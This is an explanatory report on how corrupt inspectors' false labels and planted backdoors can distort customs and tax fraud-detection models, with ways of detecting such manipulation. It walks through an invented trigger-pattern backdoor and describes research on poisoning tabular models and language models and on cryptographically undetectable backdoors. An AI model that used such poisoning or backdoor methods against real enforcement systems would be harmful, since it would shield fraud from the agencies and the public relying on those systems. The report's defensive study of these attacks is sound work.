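Suppose that half the shipments in the leaf belong to the example importer and that the others also have a recorded violation rate of 0.30. Steering that hides 40% of the importer's violations now lowers the leaf's rate only to 0.24, so inspections continue. Steering would have to hide more than two thirds of the importer's violations to bring the rate below 0.20. If the importer accounts for a third of the leaf or less, even hiding every violation would not bring the rate below 0.20.

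Pooling can also work in the importer's favour. If the other shipments in the leaf have a rate of only 0.10, the honest average is exactly 0.20, and a single corrupt inspector under random assignment lowers it to 0.19. An importer that cheats therefore gains from resembling honest ones, because bribery then has to lower its learned rate by less. The false labels also lower the learned rate for the other importers in the leaf. In the first case, their rate falls from 0.30 to 0.24, although nobody paid a bribe for them.

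Customs models pool data in different ways. GraphFC, from Singh and colleagues, draws on both the client's own history and other companies' shipments of the same goods. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses a cruder feature. It ranks importers by past fraud rate and gives those above the 90th percentile a risk value of 1 and everyone else a 0. False labels don't change this value until the importer drops out of the top tenth, when it falls from 1 to 0.

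### Label-flipping experiments

Experiments with flipped labels show roughly how sensitive different models are to false labels, though the three described here used malware files or images rather than fraud records. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) trained eight models to separate malware from harmless files, using 216,352 Windows files described by 54 features, a tabular format similar to a customs database. It then retrained the models with 10% and with 20% of the training labels flipped at random in both directions. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models on test files with unaltered labels.

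| Model | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Single decision tree | 59.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% |
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

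The random forest's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when a fifth of the labels were wrong, and logistic regression's fell by 15. Oddly, though, the neural network became more accurate after the poisoning, and the support vector machine did better with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%. Even with clean labels, the single decision tree did worse than calling every file malware, which would have been right about 65% of the time if the test files had the same mix of malware and harmless files as the whole dataset. Aryal and colleagues did little tuning and acknowledge that several models fitted their training data too closely. Their results are therefore better evidence that random flipping can reduce accuracy than of how large a reduction to expect.

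Other experiments rank the models differently. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) tested models that sort malware into seven families, using 8,054 samples and flipping between 10% and 100% of the training labels. The random forest lost accuracy almost in proportion to the share of labels flipped, up to about 60%, and they rated it the least robust model they tested. XGBoost and LightGBM, which build decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, were only slightly better. The support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong.

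The number of families may explain much of that resilience. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over six other families, each wrong family gets 10% of the labels and the correct family still gets 40%. Inspection results have only two values, so the errors cannot spread out this way.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), by contrast, the random forest was the most robust model. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.75 percentage points when 5% to 20% of the labels were flipped in two sets of small images. Logistic regression lost 2.4 points on one of the sets with only 5% flipped. An agency could not safely choose a model based on these results, because how random forests rank against other models changes from one dataset to the next.

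The smallest share of labels flipped in these experiments was 5%, far above the 0.02% in the earlier example of an inspector with one client. The flips were also random and spread across the whole dataset, so the experiments measured general damage. The formula for the learned rate is probably a better guide to an attack on behalf of one importer, as long as the model gives enough weight to that importer's own record.

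### When inspections stop

So far we have assumed that the agency inspects targets regardless of their scores. In practice, a low score leads to fewer inspections. The error is then hard to correct because the agency gets new labels only for the targets it inspects, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Chance alone can start this. Suppose that officers inspect 50 of the example importer's shipments a year, that the model uses only the latest year's results, and that the agency stops inspecting if fewer than 20% of them show fraud. The binomial distribution gives the probability of nine recorded frauds or fewer:

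| | Expected learned rate | Inspections stop after one year | Inspections stop within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspectors honest | 0.30 | 4% | 34% |
| One corrupt inspector in 16, random assignment | 0.28 | 7% | 53% |
| Corrupt inspector receives 40% by steering | 0.18 | 59% | over 99% |

Even with honest inspectors, an importer that cheats on 30% of its shipments has about one chance in three of no longer being inspected within ten years, because inspections stop after a single year in which they happen to find no cheating. One corrupt inspector raises that chance to about one in two, although one seemed nearly harmless when inspections continued to supply labels. The table assumes that nobody resumes inspections once they have stopped.

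Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, so the accuracy of a cheaper test is known only for those patients. Statisticians call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects it with the work of Lakkaraju and colleagues, who formalised selective labels in machine learning in 2017. The paper also cites research showing that a model's measured performance can be badly wrong when testers use only patients with known outcomes. A customs agency that tested its model on inspected shipments would have the same problem, because the test cases would not include the lost importer's shipments and so the mistake would not count against the model.

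In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) constructed an example in which retraining a model on the cases it chose itself makes its error as large as the model allows. Translated into customs terms, every shipment is fraudulent, with 90% of one type and 10% of another. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. Raising θ raises the score of the rare type and lowers the score of the common type.

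1. With labels for all shipments, training sets θ to zero and both types get the same score.
2. If the agency starts with any θ above zero, only the rare type scores high enough for inspection.
3. Every inspected shipment turns out to be fraudulent, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum.
4. The common type, with 90% of the fraud, now has the lowest score the model can give.

All the labels in this example are true, and traders do not change their behaviour. A more flexible model might make smaller errors, but the example shows that retraining on inspected cases does not always correct the model.

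Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses the uninspected cases. For each one, the agency sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of fraud, then trains the model against the worst case within those limits. This bounds the error in each round of retraining, and the bound shrinks as the agency inspects more cases or narrows the limits. In simulated lending, where a bank learns only whether the applicants it accepts repay, the method did almost as well as training with every label. Under further assumptions, the agency can use past results to narrow the limits. If an insider had falsified those results, the limits might exclude the true probability, and the bound on the error would no longer hold.

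A simulation in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* shows another way a model can get stuck, with its estimates settling on wrong values. Fraud depends on two characteristics of an insurance claim, each between 0 and 1 and each with a true weight of 1. The insurer initially guesses weights of 2 and 1. When it always investigates the claim it considers most likely to be fraudulent, it picks one with both characteristics at their maximum 1,000 times in a row. It can learn the sum of the weights from these results, but not each weight, because 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as 1 and 1 do.

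In the randomised version, the insurer selects claims at random, each with a chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. In simulation, the estimates then reached the true weights. The paper only conjectures the conditions under which a selection method will always find the truth, and does not prove that the randomised version meets them.

Under this rule, an importer with a learned rate of 0.18 would be inspected 60% as often as one with a rate of 0.30, rather than not at all. The agency would keep receiving labels, but if steering continued, the new labels would also average 0.18.

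### The urn model and police records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to analyse software that decides where to send police patrols. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, and its colour decides which area the officer visits. The ball then goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The balls represent the software's record of crime, and an area adds nothing to that record on days when the officer doesn't visit it.

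If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each settles at a random value that depends on the balls at the start, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. If A has a crime rate of 10% and B has 11%, all visits eventually go to B.

B's share of visits grows very slowly in this urn, because A's expected count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11. If the two counts started equal, B's would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B received 90% of the visits. For any real police force, the starting record and early luck would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime.

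False labels can produce a larger gap. Suppose that instead of two areas there are two importers, each with a true fraud rate of 0.30 and ten recorded frauds, and a corrupt inspector hides 40% of the first one's violations. By the time the second importer has 100 recorded frauds, the first is expected to have about 40, and its share of inspections will have fallen from 50% to about 28%. This decline is much slower than under the threshold rule, which could end the inspections after a single year. When an agency inspects in proportion to risk, an insider's client gains its advantage gradually, so the agency has more time to notice.

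Crimes that residents report enter the record even if no officer has visited the area. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback but cannot remove it entirely. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, area A should receive 48% of the visits. Their formula gives it only 9% if reports have 1% of the weight in the record and officers' own discoveries have the other 99%. A's share rises to 38% if reports have 10% of the weight, and to 46% if they have half. A modest amount of outside evidence therefore corrects most of the error. At a port, similar evidence could come from tips, seizures by another agency or records from the exporting country. A bribed inspector could not easily suppress any of these, although the clients' rivals could send false tips.

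The urn model assumes that officers find and record crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues say there are many reasons to doubt this. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) collected evidence of false police records in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*. They examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of them, the data available to the systems came from periods of such misconduct. They count manipulated crime statistics and arrests based on planted evidence as dirty data.

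These two kinds of falsification distort a model in opposite directions. A police station that records serious crimes as minor ones lowers the learned rate for its own area, as h does for an importer. Planted evidence raises the learned rate for the area where the arrests take place, and in the urn model it would also bring more patrols there. Police forces usually disclose too little about their systems for outsiders to trace a false record to a changed prediction, and Richardson and colleagues did not trace one. Their evidence indicates that contamination is likely in some places, but it does not measure the effect.

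### What random inspections repair, and what they cost

Kim and colleagues tested the value of random inspections using import records from three unnamed African countries. Officers there had inspected nearly everything, so the true result of each simulated choice was known. In the simulation, they retrained DATE, the customs model that GraphFC was later compared with, every week for several years while the inspection rate fell to 10%. The table shows the additional revenue found towards the end, as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

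| Country | Only the riskiest shipments | 90% riskiest, 10% random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 7.9% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 11.1% |

In country T, always choosing the riskiest shipments had become little better than choosing at random. The countries that supplied some goods had changed within a few years, and the model kept selecting shipments that gave it no new information. Making a tenth of the inspections random more than tripled the revenue. The random inspections brought in very little money directly, so nearly all of the gain came from what the model learned from them. In the other two countries, the gains from random inspections barely covered their cost.

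The simulation assumes that the officer's answer is always right. It therefore shows that random inspection can repair a model that has missed a change in trade, but it doesn't show whether random inspection can repair a model that has learned from false results.

Working with the IRS, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) measured the cost for tax audits in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They simulated selecting 600 returns a year from the agency's random research audits from 2006 to 2014, with results delayed by a year.

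| How the returns were chosen | Extra tax found | Bias in the estimate of average underpayment | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Adding a share of randomly chosen audits reduced the extra tax by about 5%, but the ranges of uncertainty for the first three methods overlap, so the true loss may be smaller or even zero. The number of honest taxpayers audited needlessly would have risen only slightly. Adaptive bin sampling, which Henderson and colleagues designed, sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, favours the riskier groups, and draws at random within each. Because each return has a known chance of selection, the agency can weight the results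 to represent all taxpayers. However, the small bias in the table is an average over 20 runs, and individual runs typically missed by about 30%. An agency that gets only one run a year would therefore have an estimate with little bias but low precision.

The IRS separates its two kinds of audit more strictly than these methods do. According to Henderson and colleagues, the IRS does not use the results of ordinary audits in its Discriminant Index Function, so a bribed examiner in an ordinary audit could not influence that score.

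Some studies have found that exploration makes fraud detection worse. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) simulated 60 days of fraud checks on 12 million card transactions, with 100 checks a day. Choosing five of the 100 at random gave significantly worse results than checking only the riskiest transactions. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (Marfaing and Garcia, 2018) compared methods on three standard datasets and also found the most fraud by choosing the cases most likely to be fraudulent. Methods that used their first 100 checks for exploration did not catch up later.

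The length of the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Patterns have less time to change in 60 days than in the four or five years that Kim and colleagues simulated. Marfaing and Garcia also drew from a fixed pool of cases. Only about 0.2% of transactions in the card data were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find a fraud about once in 100 days. None of these tests included an insider, whose false labels would be another source of error for exploration to correct.

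One of the methods that did work for Carcillo and colleagues would be risky with an insider. Each day they added 1,000 random, unchecked transactions to the training data and labelled them all genuine, which improved precision by almost 6%. Fraud was so rare that nearly all of those labels were right. A customs agency that did the same would add "no fraud found" labels for an importer it had stopped inspecting, and in the running example 30% of them would be false. The agency would add these false labels even if the insider stopped entering results.

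Random inspections also correct false results slowly, because few of them reach any one importer. Suppose the example importer files 200 declarations a year. In the last year before inspections stopped, officers checked all 200 and recorded 36 frauds, or 18%. If the model keeps those results, the combined record would return to 20% after 40 honest random inspections that found 12 frauds. At a port that receives 100,000 declarations a year and picks 500 at random, this importer can expect one random inspection a year, so the correction would take about 40 years. Dropping old results sooner would remove the false labels but leave the model with almost no record of the importer.

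An agency could instead guarantee every importer a minimum number of random inspections. If honest officers inspect ten of the example importer's shipments, they have an 85% chance of finding at least two frauds, which would put that year's rate at or above the threshold. An importer that cheats on only 5% of its shipments would have a 9% chance of the same result. The guarantee would be hard to extend to small importers. Toamasina had roughly 1,500 importers and 16,000 declarations a year, so ten inspections per importer would have meant inspecting nearly every declaration. The guarantee is more practical for large, regular importers, which also have the most to gain from corrupting a model.

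This depends on who carries out the random inspections. With one corrupt inspector in 16 and random assignment, the chance of recording at least two frauds in the ten shipments falls only from 85% to 82%. If someone steers 40% of the inspections to that inspector, the chance falls to 56%, and if all ten go to that inspector, it is zero. Choosing shipments at random is therefore of limited use if someone can still choose the inspector.

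## Hidden triggers and altered models

False inspection results protect an importer by improving its record, so smugglers lose that protection when they switch to another company. A backdoor protects any shipment that carries a chosen pattern, whichever company files the declaration. Planting a backdoor takes more skill than recording a false result. The evidence for backdoors comes from experiments and mathematical proofs rather than from customs or tax cases.

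### How a backdoor works

In an invented example, the trigger is a declared weight ending in 77 together with a count of exactly 41 packages. Many models would not use those digits at all.

1. The attacker chooses the pattern because honest declarations rarely contain it.
2. Over several months, a cooperating broker files declarations with the pattern. Some of the shipments contain fraud, but a bribed inspector records "no fraud found" for all of them.
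3. The agency retrains its model. Every past declaration with the pattern now has a harmless outcome, so the model learns to give the pattern a low score.
4. The agency tests the new model and finds the same accuracy as before. Among 10,000 test declarations, the pattern might occur twice by chance. Even if the model got both of them wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.
5. A new company files a declaration with the pattern for a fraudulent shipment. The goods and the route look risky, but the score is low and the shipment goes to the green lane.

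In mathematical terms, let f be the model that honest data would have produced, f* the backdoored model, and T(x) the case x with the trigger added. The attacker wants two things:

- f*(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary cases
- f*(T(x)) = "no fraud" for every case, including fraudulent ones

The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases that get the outcome the attacker wants.

The inspector's false results in the second step make this a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, only honest shipments carry the pattern during training, and the inspector truthfully records "no fraud found". *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) concentrates on clean-label attacks because outside contributors often have no control over the labels. A customs broker, who also has no control over inspection results, could attempt a clean-label backdoor without bribing anyone.

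### Records, code and model file

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the data, changing the training code, and altering the model after training. Different staff can have access to the data, the code and the model, and retraining does not always remove the backdoor.

| Point of attack | Who can reach it | What remains after retraining from scratch |
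|---|---|---|
| Training records | Importers and brokers can supply the pattern, inspectors and auditors the labels; database administrators can change both | The backdoor returns if the planted records are still in the data |
| Training code and settings | Data scientists, and contractors who build or maintain the model | The backdoor returns, even with honest records, if the agency runs the same code |
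| Finished model file | Data scientists, contractors, and system administrators who install the file | Nothing, if the records and code are clean |

A data scientist could change the training program so that it adds the trigger pattern to a few harmless cases each time it runs. The agency's database would then contain no false entries, and repeating old inspections would not reveal the tampering. Someone who alters the finished model file doesn't need the training data. Signing the file would make it possible to detect a later swap, but not a backdoor that was already there.

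The last row of the table applies only if the agency discards the old model file. If it keeps the file and continues training the model on newer cases, the backdoor may survive.

### From pictures to tables

Backdoor research began with images. In BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the trigger is a small patch of pixels. An attacker has less freedom with tabular data, because a product code has to exist and a weight has to be plausible for the goods.

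*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks that succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most tests, which included one on a table of 589,000 loans. The attacks usually required poisoning no more than 3% of the training rows, and they hardly changed the models' accuracy on ordinary data. They also worked on XGBoost, a tree-based model. The simplest trigger was a single value 10% beyond its normal range, which a basic validity check would catch. A less conspicuous trigger combined the most common values of three features, so each value alone looked ordinary. In one test on forestry data, an attack that changed the labels of the poisoned rows (dirty-label) needed 37 such rows, and one that left the labels unchanged (clean-label) needed 121.

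Tajalli and colleagues used an optimisation program to find a more effective trigger, which shifts many features at once. They designed it on a neural network and then tested it against XGBoost. With 1% of the rows poisoned, it succeeded about 99% of the time on a census table of 32,561 rows and about 94% of the time on a bank marketing table of 11,162 rows. It also worked on Google's commercial AutoML service, which gave no warning. Skill in designing the trigger made a large difference. On the census table, with 2% of the rows poisoned, the trigger made of three common values succeeded against XGBoost only 19% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the optimised one.

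They also tested a table of credit card transactions, 0.2% of them fraudulent, and reported success rates of about 99.9% both for making fraud look genuine and for making genuine transactions look fraudulent. The first result is hard to interpret. If the test covered all kinds of transaction, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 99.8%, because almost all the transactions were already genuine. The second result is more convincing, but it required so many poisoned rows that false frauds outnumbered real ones by about five to one, which a fraud department would probably notice.

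In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) ran the test that most closely matches enforcement, using real vehicle insurance claims, about 6% of which were fraudulent. They trained a small neural network and a tree-based model on 12,335 claims. Each model caught 95.7% of the frauds in the test data, but only about 12% of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. They then designed three fake claims, each with a different pattern, labelled them legitimate and added them to the training data in growing numbers.

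These attacks mostly failed. When the added rows were all copies of one claim, the model usually needed at least 200 of them before it cleared even that exact claim. In one case the neural network cleared the claim after only 40 copies, mainly because the pattern included a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data. When the added claims varied and shared only the pattern, the attack never succeeded against the tree-based model, even with 1,000 added rows. One of the three patterns had some effect on the neural network, but not reliably.

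The same method worked almost immediately on a health insurance table, where adding one row could halve the predicted cost of a case identical to it. Kühlem and colleagues suggest this table was easier to attack because it had fewer features, some with rare but influential values, and because the models trained on it were more complex.

Tajalli and colleagues succeeded on a table about as large as the vehicle claims data while poisoning a much smaller share of the rows. Their trigger could alter any feature, whereas Kühlem and colleagues chose patterns by hand and kept the claims realistic. The vehicle insurance models were also tuned to miss as few frauds as possible, which probably made it harder to push a case below the threshold. The two experiments used different data, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

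### Does more clean data help?

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a large dataset protects language models from a few poisoned records, which make up a tiny share of it. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

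With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' data. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

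These results are a reason to count poisoned records instead of calculating percentages, but the figure of 250 does not apply to customs. The models tested were far larger than a typical fraud model, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn.

Clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and falsely labelled 7. The training data also included other digits, correctly labelled and without the patch. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

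Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show which feature caused the label. It could be the patch or the kind of image. Clean examples of the same kind, without the patch, rule out the second possibility. They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same kind. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the kind of example, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 if there are no clean examples. L rises to 0.63 with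 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 0.76 with 100,000, but stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated.

If the poisoned records in a customs database all concern frozen fish, the database would normally also contain plenty of untampered frozen fish records without the pattern, including some for fraudulent shipments. Those records would help a model link the low risk to the pattern rather than to the fish. An agency that trained a test model only on a suspicious batch of records could therefore find no backdoor and wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues tested neural networks on images and text, not decision trees or inspection records.

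In the image experiment, the patch almost always worked on digits from 0 to 4, even without the extra clean data. The clean data spread the backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned. The equivalent in customs would be a pattern planted in fish shipments that later also protected furniture shipments.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the bank could not detect this backdoor by testing the model.

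Their first theorem covers any classifier. It assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An application with a valid signature in its less important digits gets the outcome the company wants, and every other application gets the normal result. Without the key, finding even one application that the original and altered models treat differently would take an impractically long search. Seeing signed applications does not help anyone produce a new one.

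The theorem protects the backdoor against a bank that can only submit cases and read the results. A reviewer who examined the program might notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

The second theorem is stronger but much narrower. It covers random-feature networks, which have one hidden layer whose weights come from a random draw and stay fixed. Such a network decides by the sign of this sum:

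w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

Training adjusts only the weights w, while the values g and b come from the random draw. The company replaces this draw with one that looks random but depends on a secret key. Adding the key to any input x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and so does the decision. No efficient test can distinguish this network from one built honestly, even with access to all the weights and the training data, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think. But anyone who sees one application before and after the key is added can work out the key.

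Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any neural network, with one additional layer, so that continued training by the standard method leaves all its weights unchanged. A bank therefore could not remove a backdoor from such a network with a little extra training of this kind. Retraining from scratch would still remove it if the bank used clean code and drew the random numbers itself.

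An inspector who can only write labels cannot plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If a training procedure can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install through training.

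In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, a simple secret rule about a sequence of numbers gave the attacker 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender 85% to 93%. With a rule that mixed all the numbers using secret weights, neither did better than guessing. The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and already has enough examples labelled as triggered or not. A customs agency that does not know the pattern would struggle to collect those examples.

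For an agency, the cryptographic risk therefore comes mainly from contractors and data scientists, who can control the random numbers, the code or the finished file. The stronger theorem does not cover tree-based models. The first theorem does, but a file containing only decision trees has no obvious place for a signature check, so a contractor would probably have to hide it in the surrounding software. Rounding the declared values before scoring could destroy a signature that depends on their last digits.

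### Would a backdoor work on an enforcement model?

Some scoring methods cannot be manipulated with a hidden trigger. SAGAR's formula uses only four past fraud rates, so a weight ending in 77 cannot affect the score. A model like GraphFC, which builds combined features from raw fields such as weight and quantity, is more vulnerable in principle, though Singh and colleagues did not test it for backdoors.

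The number of poisoned records needed could be a serious obstacle when the table is small. At Toamasina, an inspector handled about 1,000 declarations a year, so planting 200 false ones would take a fifth of a year's work. In tax, there could be too few audits to plant that many, as with the IRS's 82 audits of high-risk partnership returns.

When fraud is rare, a run of "no fraud found" results for a pattern also gives the model little information. If 2% of similar shipments are fraudulent, 30 unpoisoned shipments have a 55% chance of containing no fraud. If 30% are fraudulent, the chance is about one in 44,000, so 30 such results would be strong evidence that the pattern indicates safety. An attacker would therefore need to plant the pattern in shipments that otherwise look risky, which supervisors are also most likely to review.

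How well a tree-based model resists poisoning depends a lot on its settings. The tree-based model that resisted Kühlem and colleagues' attacks on vehicle claims had to keep at least 170 claims in each leaf. Suppose 30 poisoned shipments all have the result "no fraud found". If the minimum is 20, a tree can put them in a leaf of their own with a recorded fraud rate of zero. If the minimum is 170, they have to share a leaf with at least 140 others. With 140 others, 30% of them fraudulent, the leaf's rate is 42 ÷ 170, or about 25%, which is still above the 20% threshold used in the earlier examples.

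When Kühlem and colleagues lowered the minimum leaf size to 20 and made the model more complex in other ways, it performed well but became much easier to attack. They changed several settings together, so the leaf size may not be the main cause. A data scientist could make similar changes openly, presenting them as an attempt to improve accuracy, and rely on an inspector to supply the false results.

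Frequent retraining helps the agency if old records drop out, as they do with SAGAR's moving window. Honest random inspections would also weaken the backdoor. Suppose the model has a leaf containing only the 30 poisoned shipments, and the agency randomly inspects 5% of new shipments with the pattern. If 160 such shipments arrive and all are fraudulent, inspectors would record about eight frauds. The leaf's fraud rate would then be 8 ÷ 38, or 21%, and the pattern would no longer protect the shipments that carry it.

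Experiments suggest that retraining is less dependable when the poisoned rows stay in the data. Tajalli and colleagues changed the distribution of several features, as happens when trade patterns shift, and retrained two neural networks. The attack's success rate fell to between 19% and 24% for one but stayed above 91% for the other. They did not try this with XGBoost.

### Why a bribed official might choose something simpler

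None of the customs and tax cases described so far involved a backdoored model. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried to use one, because investigators mostly followed complaints, payments, access records and assignment patterns, and no account mentions a search for a hidden trigger.

Even so, most of the officials in these cases could help a client without touching a model. To use a backdoor planted through records, an official would have to know which features the model uses, arrange months of suitable declarations and wait for the next retraining. The client would then have to reproduce the pattern exactly. A written rule, a random inspection or a tip-off could still send the shipment to the red lane.

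The attack is also hard to test. An official who cannot query the model would have to send a shipment through to find out whether the trigger works, and even then a low score might have another cause.

A backdoor makes more sense for someone who never handles individual cases. A contractor cannot mark a container as checked, but may control the code, the settings and the finished model. The contractor could sell the same trigger to several clients, and it might keep working after the contract ended, until the agency replaced the model. But each additional client would increase the chance that an honest inspector opened one of the clients' shipments or that a client revealed the trigger.

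## Finding manipulation in data, labels and models

An agency can search for manipulation by comparing an inspector's results with outside measurements, colleagues' results or a second inspection, and by testing the training data and the model. Without these checks, it is relying on an honest inspector to open the right container by chance. Outside measurements are usually the strongest evidence because a bribed inspector has the least control over them.

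### Evidence the inspector does not control

The customs data from Toamasina include both the weight the importer declared and the weight the port measured on arrival. If a container declared at 10 tonnes weighs 14, and the inspector recorded "no fraud found" without correcting the weight, there is reason to question the inspector. But weighing a container can't reveal that its value was understated. According to the World Bank study, 67% of the fraud in Madagascar's customs records is understated value, 27% is understated quantity, 5% is a wrong product code and less than 1% is a false country of origin. Weighing could therefore expose only about a quarter of the recorded fraud. The true proportions may differ, since the records will undercount any type of fraud that inspectors take bribes to ignore.

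The exporting country's records can expose a false price. *The use of detailed statistical data in customs reform* argues that an exporter that pays no export tax has no motive to misstate the shipment, so it is reasonable to blame the importer for any gap between the two countries' figures. But national figures hardly ever match. *Measurement Error and Counterfactuals in Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2023) cites research by Linsi, Burgoon and Mügge that found discrepancies between almost all pairs of countries, and treats the two figures as imprecise measurements of the same trade.

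*Containing Tariff Evasion* (Anne, Chalendard and colleagues, 2023) compares individual containers instead of national totals. It matches French export declarations with Madagascan import declarations from 2014 to 2016 by container number, and allows for freight and insurance, which importers' figures normally include and exporters' do not. If importers had reported these goods as the exporters did, Madagascar's tariff revenue from them would have been 24% higher. Five importers accounted for three quarters of the loss.

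However, in more than two fifths of the containers, the discrepancy raised the importer's tariff bill. Few importers would do that on purpose. If honest mistakes were equally common in both directions, they would explain about two thirds of the discrepancies that lowered the bill. An investigator who treated every discrepancy as fraud would therefore accuse many honest importers. It would be better to start with the discrepancies that cost the most revenue.

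The method is also better at finding dishonest importers than corrupt inspectors. Anne and colleagues found that the identities of the importer and exporter predicted the gaps best, while the inspector's identity explained little. Inspectors' corrections to declared values recovered only 1.8% of the lost tariffs, which could reflect corruption or just the difficulty of spotting a false price. To check inspectors, an agency would have to find the containers with large gaps that inspectors passed without correction and see whether the same inspectors' names recur.

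Many shipments would escape this check. French declarations with a container number covered 76% of the weight exported to Madagascar but only 28% of the value, because expensive goods often travel by air. An exporter could also give a customer a false invoice and declare the same low price in France, which would leave no gap.

A second analyst can use a stored scanner image to look inside a container after it has left the port. The image may show hidden goods or a load that doesn't match the declaration, but not what the importer paid. A later audit of the importer's accounts can show that, because the payments to the supplier should match the declared price. Audits take longer, and if the agency uses the same risk score to choose both audits and inspections, an importer with a falsely low score will escape both.

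Outside evidence helps only if someone acts on it. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), whose research in Madagascar included a randomised trial, concluded that better information helps curb customs fraud but that corruption appears to weaken the effect. An agency should therefore send mismatches between outside evidence and an inspector's result to someone other than that inspector.

### Comparing inspectors with one another

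An agency can also look for inspectors who find less fraud than their colleagues when checking the same type of goods. Suppose that 20% of electronics shipments and 2% of cement shipments contain fraud, and that two honest inspectors find all of it. One checks 80 electronics shipments and 20 cement shipments, and finds fraud in 16.4% of them on average. The other checks 20 electronics shipments and 80 cement shipments, and finds fraud in 5.6%. Comparing these overall rates would make the second inspector look lax, only because more of that inspector's shipments were cement.

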